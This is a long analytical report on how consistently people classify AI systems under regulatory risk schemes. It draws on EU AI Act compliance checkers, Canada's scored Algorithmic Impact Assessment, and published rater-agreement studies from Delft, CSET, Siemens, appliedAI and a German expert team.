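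*The EU’s AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), a review by another law firm, ZwillGen, reports that the checker works well for people who already understand their system in some detail, and that it leads them to the relevant articles. The checker gives less help with the opening questions, where users have to identify their own role and say whether they have a general-purpose model or a system. In ZwillGen's experience, clients need the most help with these questions.

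A user who is unsure whether the software counts as AI sees five boxes containing elements of the legal definition. When the reviewer ticked only three, the checker classed the system as out of scope. ZwillGen expects some people to tick a doubtful box to be safe and others to read it narrowly and leave it empty. Two providers of near-identical software could then get opposite results on whether the Act applies. Most of the pop-up notes repeat the official text, so they do not always help. ZwillGen recommends using the checker as a starting review and taking legal advice, especially on high-risk tools.

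### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the scoring rules as of May 2026. There are 65 questions about risk, which produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
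|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning consultations and measures such as audit trails, bias checks and ways to appeal. If a department earns at least 80 percent of these points (62 or more), it deducts 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score doesn't change.

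The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

- Level I, little to no impact: 0 to 25 percent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 percent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 percent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 percent.

Higher levels bring stricter requirements, including for peer review and human involvement. Like the EU's tiers, the levels determine which duties apply, but the two are not equivalent.

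The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which is too low to qualify for the deduction. The raw score is 17.8 percent of the current maximum, which corresponds to Level I, the same level shown on the form. The level-specific rules therefore did not require the department to arrange peer review or give notice.

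A single answer would probably not change that result. In *aia-eia-js*, a public copy of the tool's code, each answer has a fixed weight. In the example, a "yes" is worth 3 points and a "no" is worth 0. The Employment Insurance system would need five more 3-point answers to reach Level II.

A system near a cut-off is much more sensitive. Take an invented system with 84 raw points and suppose that one three-point answer changes from "no" to "yes":

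| Answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Score after any deduction | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 40 | 84 | 49.7 | II |
| One risk answer changed | 87 | 40 | 87 | 51.5 | III |
| Risk answer changed, more mitigation | 87 | 61 | 87 | 51.5 | III |
| Risk answer changed, one further mitigation point | 87 | 62 | 73.95 | 43.8 | II |

The changed risk answer raises the system to Level III, and the 62nd mitigation point returns it to Level II. The deduction can offset much more than one answer. A system with 99 raw points, or 58.6 percent, also falls to Level II if its mitigation score is high enough.

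The published ranges also leave small gaps. A score of 85 or 86 points falls between 50 and 51 percent, so its level depends on how the software rounds.

The points are policy choices. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board sets the points for each question by its significance relative to the others, and has adjusted the scoring while adding questions. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI governance tools, describes an earlier version with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Thirty points may therefore be a different percentage, and possibly a different level, in different versions.

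### When the respondent does not know

The Treasury Board instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. For risk questions, this treats an unknown answer as low risk. If the team behind the invented system could not answer the three-point question, it would record 84 points and Level II, even if the true answer was "yes". For mitigation questions, the instruction is cautious because an unknown safeguard earns no credit.

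The Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* form starts at Level 1, a low tier, with a score of zero before the user enters any answers.

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when they are likely to know least, and again before the system goes into production. In the second round they can replace guesses with facts, and they should publish that version as final.

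In the EU tools' branching forms, someone who is unsure about a yes-or-no question has to stop and get help or pick a branch. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that uncertain users may carry on with an answer that could be wrong. The Siemens tool lets users explain their answers, which could help a later reviewer, but the explanations do not affect the tier.

### How errors behave in the two designs

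In a branching questionnaire, the effect of a mistake depends on where it occurs. If a provider of CV-ranking software wrongly answers "no" to the definition of AI, the questionnaire treats the software as outside the Act and the provider never sees the employment question. A mistake about whether the software interacts directly with people would affect only a transparency duty. Some mistakes make no difference, such as overlooking an Annex III use for a medical device that is already high-risk under Annex I.

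Small error rates can add up over a series of steps. If a user has a 95 percent chance of completing each of the seven steps in the Siemens tool correctly, and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing all seven correctly is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. The tier will be right somewhat more often than that, since not every mistake changes it.

When a questionnaire adds up points, scattered mistakes may not change a system's level. If a user answered 20 yes-or-no questions worth 3 points each, with a 10 percent chance of getting each one wrong, they would make two mistakes on average. If those mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the standard deviation of the total would be 3 × √(20 × 0.1), or about 4 points. Each Canadian level is roughly 42 points wide, so most systems would keep their level, but the system with 84 points could easily change levels.

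Mistakes average out only if they go in both directions. If a respondent is unsure about ten three-point questions and chooses the lower answer each time, the score drops by 30 points, or nearly 18 percentage points. Adding more questions would not correct this bias.

Adding up points can also let harmless answers offset a serious one. In an extreme case, a system could score all 52 points for its impact and all 8 for the type of decision, but none for anything else. Its 60 points would be 35.5 percent of the maximum, so the form would classify it as Level II, "moderate impact". In a branching form, one serious answer can be enough to put a system in a high tier. Under the AI Act, for example, a listed system that profiles people is high-risk however good its data and documentation are.

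A wrong answer is also harder to trace in a scored form than in a branching one. The Canadian results page explains the rating, but a borderline level may depend on many answers that each look minor.

### A shift-planning tool with two possible tiers

A supermarket chain might use software to plan shifts. One version predicts how many customers will come each hour, works out how many staff the shop needs and fills the shifts with employees who have marked themselves available. Another version also uses each employee's record of lateness and missed shifts to decide who gets the busiest and best-paid hours.

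Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics. The European Commission distinguishes these from systems that rely on neutral facts tied to the job, such as a forklift permit or the availability workers have entered themselves. Punctuality, ratings and the rate at which someone accepts offered shifts count as behavioural. The draft guidelines of May 2026 include a scheduler very similar to the second version, which ranks workers for each slot using such data. The Commission classifies it as high-risk and rules out the exemption, because the ranking affects people's pay and access to work.

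The first version falls outside this listed use, provided its neutral criteria do not stand in for something like ethnicity. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in its alert for US businesses, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), says shift-scheduling software may look routine outside Europe but is a type the Commission presumes to be high-risk. The firm advises companies to remove behavioural data that could skew opportunities or pay.

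Suppose the vendor sells the second version, and two of its employees complete the Siemens questionnaire separately. The product manager works from the sales brochure, which describes "staffing based on expected customer demand". The engineer knows that the program also uses attendance records. Both answer that the vendor sells the system in the EU, that it is AI, that it is not used for any prohibited practice and that no listed product law applies.

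Their answers diverge at the Annex III question. The product manager sees no listed use that matches demand planning and selects "none of the above", so the questionnaire rates the system as minimal risk, assuming no transparency duty applies. The engineer selects the use on allocating tasks by behaviour. At the next step, the engineer might think the software does only preparatory work, since a shop manager approves the rota. But the program evaluates how reliable each employee is, so the engineer answers "yes" to profiling, and the questionnaire rates the system as high-risk. The engineer is right on the Commission's reading, though the product manager has not lied or tried to avoid any duties.

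Sharing all the facts would resolve this disagreement, but not every one. Suppose the software uses no attendance records, but learns from declined offers that an employee never works on Saturdays, and stops offering them Saturday shifts. The engineer could call this behaviour, because the Commission counts the rate of declined offers as a behavioural signal. The product manager could call it availability, because the Commission's example of neutral availability concerns what workers themselves indicate in a scheduling tool, and declining every Saturday shift arguably indicates when they are available.

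The choice of questionnaire can also change the result. The Siemens question on Annex III lists the specific uses, but the Future of Life Institute's lists only the eight areas, with the details behind a link. A user assessing the simple, forecast-only version of the software could reasonably tick "Employment, workers management" because the program manages workers. The next question is about significant risk, where "Yes" leads to a high-risk classification and "No" to an instruction that the provider register the software in the EU database. Neither the classification nor the registration requirement applies to a system that is not on the Annex III list.

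A tool with fixed rules always gives the same result for the same answers, so all these differences come from the answers or the choice of form. Rerunning a questionnaire on stored answers therefore doesn't test how reliable it is in use. Testers need several people to answer independently about the same system, and to record every answer as well as the final tier, so they can see which questions people answered differently.

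One remedy is to replace legal questions with factual ones. For the shift planner, the form could ask "Which of these does the software use to decide who works when?" and list lateness, missed shifts, declined offers, ratings, qualifications and stated availability. The questionnaire's builder would decide in advance which items count as behaviour. Respondents who know the facts would be more likely to agree, including about the declined Saturdays, but the tier could still be wrong if the builder misread the law. The product manager would still need to ask the engineer what data the program uses.

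## Experiments in which people classify AI systems

Published experiments in which several people classify the same AI systems are rare. A group at Delft University of Technology ran one with the EU's tiers, but had only 16 participants. In a United States survey, more than 360 respondents rated AI systems on simpler scales than legal tiers. A trial at Siemens had 78 participants, but each classified a system of their own, so there was nothing to compare their answers with.

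### The Delft experiment

Hanif and colleagues turned a draft of the AI Act into a decision tree of 20 questions, with help from two legal experts. They recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven with a legal background and nine without. Each participant received the relevant articles and annexes in advance, classified four systems from that text alone, and then classified four others with the tree. The researchers rotated the systems so that eight people classified each one without the tree and eight with it.

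Four of the systems were "obvious" cases that the draft covered. The other four came from publications that describe them as difficult: a truck-driver fatigue monitor, a social robot for children with autism, speech transcription software and a program that predicts reoffending. The researchers scored accuracy only on the obvious cases because they had no firm reference labels for the rest.

Accuracy on the obvious cases was 65.6 percent without the tree and 71.9 percent with it, which is 21 correct answers out of 32 against 23. The percentages in Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, the master's thesis behind the study, allow a count for each system:

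| System | Reference label | Correct without tree | Correct with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification of political protesters | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Recognition of patients' emotions | High-risk | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Chatbot that converses in place of a person | Transparency duties only | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Total | | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

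The whole gain came from the two lower tiers. In the two upper tiers, where errors harm the public most, participants with the tree got slightly fewer answers right. Participants without legal training, for whom the researchers mainly built the tree, did worst on the high-risk system. Three of four classified it correctly from the legal text, but only one of five did with the tree.

The spam filter was the easiest case, a standard example of minimal risk. Even so, three of the eight people who classified it without the tree got it wrong with the legal text in front of them.

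The patient system accounts for a quarter of the accuracy score, and its reference label is open to question. Hanif and colleagues list emotion recognition among the adopted Act's changes to Annex III, so some of the participants who answered "transparency duties only" may have had a defensible answer under the draft.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Participants | Obvious, without tree | Obvious, with tree | Hard, without tree | Hard, with tree |
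|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Non-legal | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Every value is well below 0.67, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. With the tree, non-lawyers agreed more on the obvious cases, about as much as the lawyers who used it. On the hard cases, they agreed no more than random labels would.

The obvious cases consisted of one system from each tier, which also favoured a high alpha. Equally skilled raters would probably get a lower alpha in a real company, where most systems are minimal-risk.

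Lawyers agreed with each other less when they used the decision tree than when they didn't, on both kinds of case. Hanif and colleagues suggest that lawyers recognise the right tier intuitively, and that going through the questions one by one leads them to different answers. This is plausible, but the study had only seven lawyers, and only a few of them classified each system in each condition.

### Why the tree divided people

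The robot for children with autism records their behaviour to assist their treatment. Without the tree, most participants called it high-risk. They reasoned that transparency duties alone would not be enough because autistic children are a vulnerable group, but that a system designed to help them should not be banned. With the tree, most answers were either "prohibited" or "transparency duties only".

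The likely cause is the decision tree's opening question, "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?" Some participants thought about a machine recording vulnerable children and answered yes, which took them to the questions about banned practices, where many stopped. Others thought about the benefit to the children and answered no. They were then asked whether the system interacts with people, which a robot does, so they assigned it transparency duties without reaching the questions about high-risk uses.

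The same thing happened in the case about patients' emotions. Nearly half of those who used the tree put the system in the transparency tier because they thought a system meant to help patients would not seriously breach anyone's rights. Across the four obvious cases, the correct number of "high-risk" answers was 8 both with and without the tree. Participants gave 8 without it and 4 with it, according to the thesis's figures.

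The tree opened with a question about harm that the AI Act does not require providers to answer. This replaced the fairly narrow task of matching a system against a list with a broad judgement about values. One participant with a legal background asked when harm becomes "significant", which the draft did not make clear.

This fault in the Delft tree is not inherent to decision trees. The Siemens questionnaire has no such question. A similar split could occur in the Future of Life Institute's checker, which asks about "a significant risk of harm", but only after the user has selected an Annex III area.

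Participants disagreed about the truck-driver case, in which a system measures a driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to continue. Without the tree, half called the system prohibited and the rest were split across the other three tiers, and using the tree made little difference. Those who wanted a ban said that pushing tired people to drive longer violates their dignity and distorts their behaviour. Others thought the system would benefit drivers and employers, and treated it as an ordinary high-risk workplace tool.

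The one-sentence description probably caused part of this disagreement. It did not specify whether the driver can switch the sound off, or whether the employer uses it to get a driver safely to the next lay-by or to extend the shift. Several participants said they had to make assumptions, and asked for the system's purpose, data, output and social context.

Participants with legal training still disagreed about the hard cases. Most participants who classified the reoffending program without the tree called it prohibited, although such programs are high-risk in the article it came from. Some lawyers argued that repeat offenders are a vulnerable group, which the draft protected from exploitation. Participants disagreed less sharply about whether the transcription software interacts with people enough for transparency duties to apply.

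Participants' personal outlook also affected their classifications. Several with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited. When a questionnaire uses broad terms, a strict reader and a lenient one can both answer honestly and still disagree about most systems.

The decision tree also had no branch for the Article 6(3) exemption, which the legislators added after the draft. Participants therefore never had to decide whether a task was "narrow", "procedural" or "preparatory". The Delft results don't show how well people agree on these terms, which are among the least certain in the final law. However, the final Annex III is more detailed than the draft's, which may make some listed uses easier to recognise.

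### How much 32 answers can show

The accuracy gain is too small to distinguish from chance. If each answer is treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the tree's effect runs from about 16 percentage points worse to 29 points better. A study would need roughly 860 answers in each condition, rather than the 32 in the Delft study, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of this size.

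Alpha is just as fragile. With the tree, seven of eight participants put the chatbot in the right tier and one called it prohibited. If that person had agreed with the others, alpha for the obvious cases would have been 0.52 instead of 0.44. This difference of 0.08 is two-thirds of the improvement the study reports for all participants. It is also as large as the fall in alpha among lawyers, whose figures are based on even fewer answers.

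Different people classified each system with and without the tree, which also weakens the comparison. The thesis's figures imply that two of the eight people who classified the chatbot without the tree were lawyers, compared with five of the eight who classified it with the tree. Most of the accuracy gain came from classifications of the chatbot, and the extra lawyers may explain some of that gain.

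Everyone also used the tree second, after practising on four systems. Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that learning and the order of the cases may have affected the results. Practice could explain why participants who did not know the Act worked faster with the tree. Those who knew the Act became slower despite the practice, so the tree probably slowed them down. On average, participants needed 103 seconds per system with the tree and 96 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

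People working from the legal text gave 21 correct answers out of 32, so the true accuracy of similar people on these four systems probably lies between 48 and 80 percent. Even at 80 percent, people who work with AI would misclassify one obvious case in five. Despite its small sample, the study is therefore reasonable evidence that classification from the draft was unreliable, but it is weak evidence about whether a decision tree helps.

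More participants alone would not solve the problem, because each kind of case had only four systems, and a different four might have given quite different results. Replacing the spam filter and the chatbot with two systems like the truck-driver monitor would have lowered both accuracy and agreement, regardless of which tool people used. A better experiment could ask 43 people to classify 20 systems each in each condition, which would also give about 860 answers per condition. In practice, it would need somewhat more answers, since those from the same person tend to be similar.

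### The CSET survey

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a much larger experiment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET developed four classification frameworks in discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security and a group of experts at the OECD. It recruited members of the public through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent read one framework and used it to classify three to five systems from short descriptions. In two rounds, in September and December 2020, 361 people made 1,831 classifications.

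The frameworks describe a system's characteristics and do not assign a legal tier:

| Framework | What respondents classified | Levels of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none |
| B | Autonomy and impact | Significant, some, minimal |
| C | Autonomy and impact | Action, decision, perception |
| D | Nine characteristics, including sector, impact, type of data, task and autonomy | High, medium, low, none |

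In the first three frameworks, impact has three levels and measures how badly the system's decisions could affect safety, national security, civil rights or an organisation's operations. This is fairly close to a risk tier. Autonomy measures how much the system does without a person. At framework C's "perception" level the system only flags information, at "decision" it makes a recommendation or prediction, and at "action" it also carries out the decision.

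Aiken calls a classification consistent if at least 65 percent of respondents chose the same level for a system, and accurate if that level also matches the experts' choice. The 65 percent threshold is undemanding. If 65 percent of people choose one level and the rest divide evenly between two others, two people picked at random will agree only about half the time.

Even so, respondents were consistent on only 44 percent of framework C's items, where an item is one characteristic of one system. They agreed on the impact of five of the eight systems, but on the autonomy of only two. Framework D did better overall, with 51 percent of items consistent and 48 percent accurate. However, these figures include easier characteristics, such as the sector. On autonomy and impact alone, D scored 43 percent, about the same as C.

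Individual accuracy followed the same pattern. With framework C, the average respondent matched the experts on 73 percent of impact items and 48 percent of autonomy items. Framework B's averages were similar, but fewer of its items reached the 65 percent threshold. Across all frameworks, respondents matched the experts on 51 percent of the items they classified.

Respondents agreed least on autonomy under framework A. For two systems, one that looks for people in distress at sea and one that scores the quality of face photographs, pairs of respondents chose the same level only 28 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from picking among four levels at random. Agreement was highest on the impact of the Aegis missile defence system, where pairs chose the same level 94 percent of the time.

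The difficulty with autonomy matters for the AI Act because several conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption depend on how much a system contributes to a human decision. A provider has to distinguish software that prepares material for an official from software that recommends an outcome. This is close to the distinction between "perception" and "decision", which CSET's respondents often could not make consistently. They were members of the public with a paragraph of information. A provider knows its product far better, but it may also have more to gain from misclassifying it.

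### The effect of a summary table

In the September round, CSET tested whether a rubric helped people classify AI systems. Everyone used framework A, but a random half could also consult the rubric, a one-page grid that described each combination of autonomy and impact. The survey questionnaire, CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, shows that the other half received the same definitions without the grid. About 97 people worked without the rubric and 85 with it.

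Respondents without the rubric matched the experts on 43 percent of items. Those who had it were more accurate and more consistent, and the difference in accuracy was statistically significant, though on a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement. Because respondents were randomly assigned to see the rubric or not, this is better evidence that an aid works than anything in the Delft study. However, it applies to simple scales, and the Act's tiers would not fit as neatly into such a rubric.

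The comparison between frameworks is harder to interpret. The OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems* reports that the share of consistent and accurate classifications was more than twice as high with C and D as with A without the rubric. But CSET tested A in September and the others in December, with a partly different set of systems. Frameworks B and C also had shorter definitions and worked examples, according to the questionnaire. Any of these changes could have contributed to the better results.

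Frameworks B and C are easier to compare, because respondents used them in the same round and the texts differ only in the names of the autonomy levels. Respondents did somewhat better with C's descriptive names than with B's "significant", "some" and "minimal". With only 16 items for each framework, the difference may be due to chance.

### Agreeing on an answer that experts reject

The CSET data include a case in which most respondents agreed on an answer that was wrong according to the reference label. Caster is a program that predicts harmful interactions between drugs, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. Among respondents using framework D, 76 percent rated its autonomy as medium, while the experts had rated it as low.

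The experts may have been wrong. Usually three to five of them classified each system, but sometimes only one did, and they disagreed on some points. Aiken therefore regards accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency. In one case, the experts decided that a credit-scoring program did not perform a critical activity, but more respondents thought it did than thought it didn't. EU legislators later put credit scoring on the high-risk list, though they applied a different test.

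Some errors came from what people already associated with a technology. The face-photograph program only scores image quality so that developers can check how reliable an image is, but 64 percent of respondents said it posed a risk to fundamental rights. Aiken suspects they were thinking of public debates about facial recognition. A compliance officer could make the same mistake by classifying facial recognition technology in general instead of the system's intended purpose.

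Respondents did best on questions about where a system is used and for what purpose, and worst on technical details. For three systems, their answers about the structure of the data were no better than random. This pattern is moderately encouraging for the AI Act, whose tiers depend mainly on use. But respondents also disagreed about the sector when the description didn't give a specific use, as with the face-photograph program.

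Expertise seemed to help only a little. Respondents who said they knew AI well were no more accurate than the others. CSET also recruited 11 US government employees, who matched the experts on 58 percent of items, compared with 52 percent for the public, but 11 people are too few to show whether professionals do better.

### The trial at Siemens

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the Siemens questionnaire with the kind of people who would use it. In the first phase, 11 employees each applied it to one of their own systems while researchers watched. The systems included a program that highlights risky clauses in contracts, a controller for heating and ventilation, and software that detects brawls in train camera footage. In the second phase, 67 employees used the questionnaire on their own and then answered a survey.

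Twenty-one of these 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about product laws and third-party assessment. The researchers conclude that most practitioners cannot reasonably be expected to know these laws well enough to answer it.

In the observed sessions, participants struggled with the definition of an AI system and with the terms "safety component", "direct interaction" with people and "synthetically generated content". Those whose systems were unfinished or had many functions often could not state their system's purpose, and hesitated over every question that depended on it.

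Some participants also misread the question about prohibited practices. They considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended use, which makes over-classification more likely. For example, someone might classify a program that monitors train passengers for violence as prohibited because they imagine an operator using it to track individuals.

Of the kinds of help offered in the trial, people opened definitions and worked examples most often, while references to the legal text were the least useful. Only 6 of the 67 people clicked to see an expert's contact details, yet the availability of an expert received the highest rating in the survey. It seems a few people needed an expert badly and the rest did not need one.

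The study measured neither reliability nor validity. Each employee classified a different system, so no system had two independent answers. The researchers also had no reference labels, so they could not say how many of the 67 results were correct. They mention misclassifications in their discussion but do not say how many there were. Their conclusion that the support features led to more consistent classifications goes beyond their data, which cover clicks, time and opinions.

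Reported difficulty is also a poor measure of error. The other 46 users may have found the questions easy because their systems were simple, or because they misunderstood a term without noticing. Schnitzer and colleagues warn of this kind of misunderstanding with "safety component", which an engineer may know in a narrower sense from machinery law. In Delft, all 16 participants called the decision tree helpful, but their agreement on the hard cases was close to zero.

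Siemens could have made the trial much more informative by asking two people from each project to complete the questionnaire separately and having its legal experts classify a random sample of the same systems. Comparing the paired answers would have measured agreement among actual users of the questionnaire who knew the product, which neither Delft nor CSET could do.

### Related studies from 2026

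Few newer studies measure agreement between human raters, and in the most relevant ones, raters do not assign systems to legal tiers. These studies still give some idea of what raters can achieve under better conditions.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements from the AI Act by whether they address a risk specific to AI, prescribe a process or demand a document. Agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. That is far above the Delft figures and just over Krippendorff's lower threshold. Agreement was highest for documents (0.73) and lowest for AI-specific risks (0.61), where the raters had to use the most judgement.

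The raters had advantages that users of a self-service tool lack. They worked from a detailed codebook and practised on 21 of the requirements, discussing their differences and revising the codebook until they agreed well enough. The final 87 requirements included those 21, which probably raised the result a little. All four raters came from the same institution and had similar training. According to the paper, their agreement shows consistency but does not prove that their reading is correct.

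Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 percent of 30 cases and differed by more than one level in only one. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised larger gaps. Most disagreements arose where the documentation described a safeguard but no file showed it was in use. Someone who classifies an AI system from its provider's documents faces the same problem. A one-level difference is more serious for legal tiers, because it can decide whether a full set of duties applies or almost none.

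Other studies examine the content of impact assessments. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), five expert raters scored the benefits, risks and mitigations that workshop participants had listed. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank things, was between 0.69 and 0.85. Raters can rank risks in the same order and still disagree about which ones are serious enough for a high tier. *LITMUS* (2026), which used three people to check descriptions of AI risks, cites earlier findings of low agreement between raters and attributes them to subjectivity and differences in the raters' own positions.

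The highest agreement comes from a study of security threats to a payment system for AI agents. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and industry answered 21 technical questions about each threat. The researchers calculated severity levels from these answers rather than asking the participants to choose them. The calculated level matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5 percent.

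This supports asking people for facts and leaving the classification to a fixed rule, but the conditions were favourable. The questionnaire specified the technical set-up for each threat, so raters did not have to work out what the system was. Each severity level also covers a range of scores, so people could answer some questions differently and still get the same level. The match rate does not correct for chance, and one person produced the reference labels. To apply this approach to the AI Act, someone would first have to translate terms such as "preparatory task" into factual questions.

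## Expert classification of real systems

In the Delft and CSET experiments, researchers asked many people about a few systems. In 2023, two German teams did the reverse, with a few specialists classifying long lists of real products and projects. Both teams used drafts of the AI Act, so their figures show how specialists read the rules at the time, not how many systems are high-risk today. Both wanted to provide better evidence for a political dispute about how many systems the Act would regulate.

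### The Commission's 5 to 15 percent

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. It needed the figure to calculate what the AI Act would cost businesses, and it did not count any systems to get it.

The Commission calculated that compliance would cost at most about €3 billion in 2025 if the requirements applied to every AI application. Legislators had not yet decided which uses to list as high-risk, so the Commission assumed that 5 to 15 percent of applications would be, reasoning that the tier was meant for exceptional circumstances. This reduced the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million.

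Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, objected in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) that the draft defined high-risk systems too broadly, and asked for a substitute impact assessment. Later that year, several national AI associations surveyed 113 startups in six countries. According to Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), about 33 percent said their main product would be high-risk. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reports that another 15 percent were undecided, which probably explains why the associations gave the high-risk share as 33 to 50 percent. About a third of the startups had not looked into the Act before the survey, and the associations were campaigning for fewer systems to count as high-risk.

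### appliedAI's 106 systems

One of the survey's organisers was appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it classified 106 systems from ten business functions, such as accounting, purchasing and human resources. It took the system descriptions from a public library of examples it had built for another project.

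A working group of appliedAI and partner companies turned the draft Act into four questions: whether a system meets the Act's definition of AI, whether it is within its scope, whether it is prohibited, and whether it is high-risk. The reviewers noted which provisions applied and, if they could not decide, why not. Lawyers and experts from the EU institutions checked the work.

The reviewers rated 19 systems high-risk (18 percent), 44 low-risk (42 percent) and 42 unclear (40 percent). "Low-risk" here includes systems with only transparency duties. The reviewers considered one more, an airport security system with facial recognition, possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18 percent, if all the unclear systems are low-risk, to 58 percent, if all are high-risk.

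Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting systems were unclear. Four parts of the draft produced 35 of the 42 unclear cases:

| Area | Unclear systems | What the reviewers could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 13 | Whether a company that looks for fraud or money laundering because the law requires it acts "on behalf of" an authority |
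| Product safety | 12 | Whether software outside a product can be its safety component, and whether backup safeguards make a difference |
| Critical infrastructure | 5 | Whether to use a national or a European definition, and what counts as a safety component |
| Employment | 5 | What counts as allocating a "task" |

The team sometimes rated similar systems differently. It rated a bank's software for detecting money laundering as high-risk because the software assesses whether someone has committed a crime. It rated another system, which flags suspicious payments, as unclear because the company using it might not be acting on behalf of an authority, although the same doubt applies to the bank.

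### Call routing and train inspection

One of the unclear employment cases was a system at Swisscom, a Swiss telecommunications company, that predicts which employee will deal best with a call and routes it to them. The draft Act covered systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, but the reviewers could not tell whether routing a call allocates a task or only suggests a course of action.

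appliedAI proposed that a prompt from an AI system should not count as a task if the worker can ignore it without personal consequences. Under that test the tier would depend on each employer's instructions, which the software's provider may not know.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the tier depends instead on the data the software uses, as with the shift planner. Sending calls in French to French speakers relies on a neutral fact about the job, while sending calls to whoever has performed best relies on behaviour. Swisscom's software assigned calls by performance, so a similar system in the EU would probably be high-risk.

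The train case came under product safety. Cameras beside a railway line photograph passing freight trains, and software finds damaged parts, sorts the damage into seven types and alerts the maintenance team. People could get hurt if the software misses a defect, which suggests that the system is a safety component, but neither the cameras nor the software is part of the train. A narrow reading of "safety component" would exclude all inspection tools that are separate from the product, while a broad reading would include almost all of them.

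The answer would have made little practical difference for the railway, because the Act's high-risk requirements do not directly apply to the section of the product annex that lists rail law. It matters more for lifts, where appliedAI describes a similar problem with a smartphone app that predicts when a lift needs maintenance.

Other unclear cases look easier to classify. The food brand Maggi offered a chatbot that suggested recipes and explained tasks such as peeling a pineapple. The reviewers hesitated because personalised instructions resemble tasks allocated according to personal traits. However, the rule on task allocation concerned work relationships, and the chatbot was mainly for customers cooking at home. Later in the same study, appliedAI concludes that private use of a cooking chatbot is probably not high-risk. A less cautious team would have reported fewer than 42 unclear systems.

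### Three specialists and 514 projects

*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) reports the other classification. Two computer scientists and a lawyer applied the Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act to 760 entries from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German government-funded platform where companies and researchers describe their own AI projects.

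The team first removed 151 entries, mostly because they did not describe a specific product clearly enough. The three specialists then classified the rest independently, 50 entries a week, and could answer "not sure". They met each week to compare results. If a project fitted several tiers, they chose the strictest. During these meetings they dropped another 70 entries with inadequate descriptions and 4 duplicates. They could not settle 21 other cases, which left 514 entries.

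Before any discussion, all three raters gave the same answer for 311 of the 514 entries, or 60.5 percent, compared with 26 percent expected by chance. Agreement between pairs ranged from 68 to 74 percent. Hauer and colleagues call this very high, given that the descriptions were not written with the AI Act in mind.

Agreement looks weaker when measured by kappa. The average pair agreed on 72 percent of entries, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.46 given the final mix of tiers, or 0.54 if "not sure" counts as a separate label. Both values are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67 and close to the 0.51 that the Delft lawyers reached on obvious cases without the decision tree, although the mix of systems differed.

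The 60.5 percent also excludes 70 inadequate descriptions and 21 unsettled cases, which include many of the hardest entries. Counting all 91 as initial disagreements would lower the share to 311 of 605, or 51 percent.

Agreement did not improve significantly as the specialists gained experience, but discussion resolved most differences quickly. Usually a computer scientist had misread a legal text or the lawyer had misunderstood the technology. This is a good argument for having a technical and a legal person classify a system together, because a compliance officer who fills in a questionnaire alone has nobody to correct either kind of mistake.

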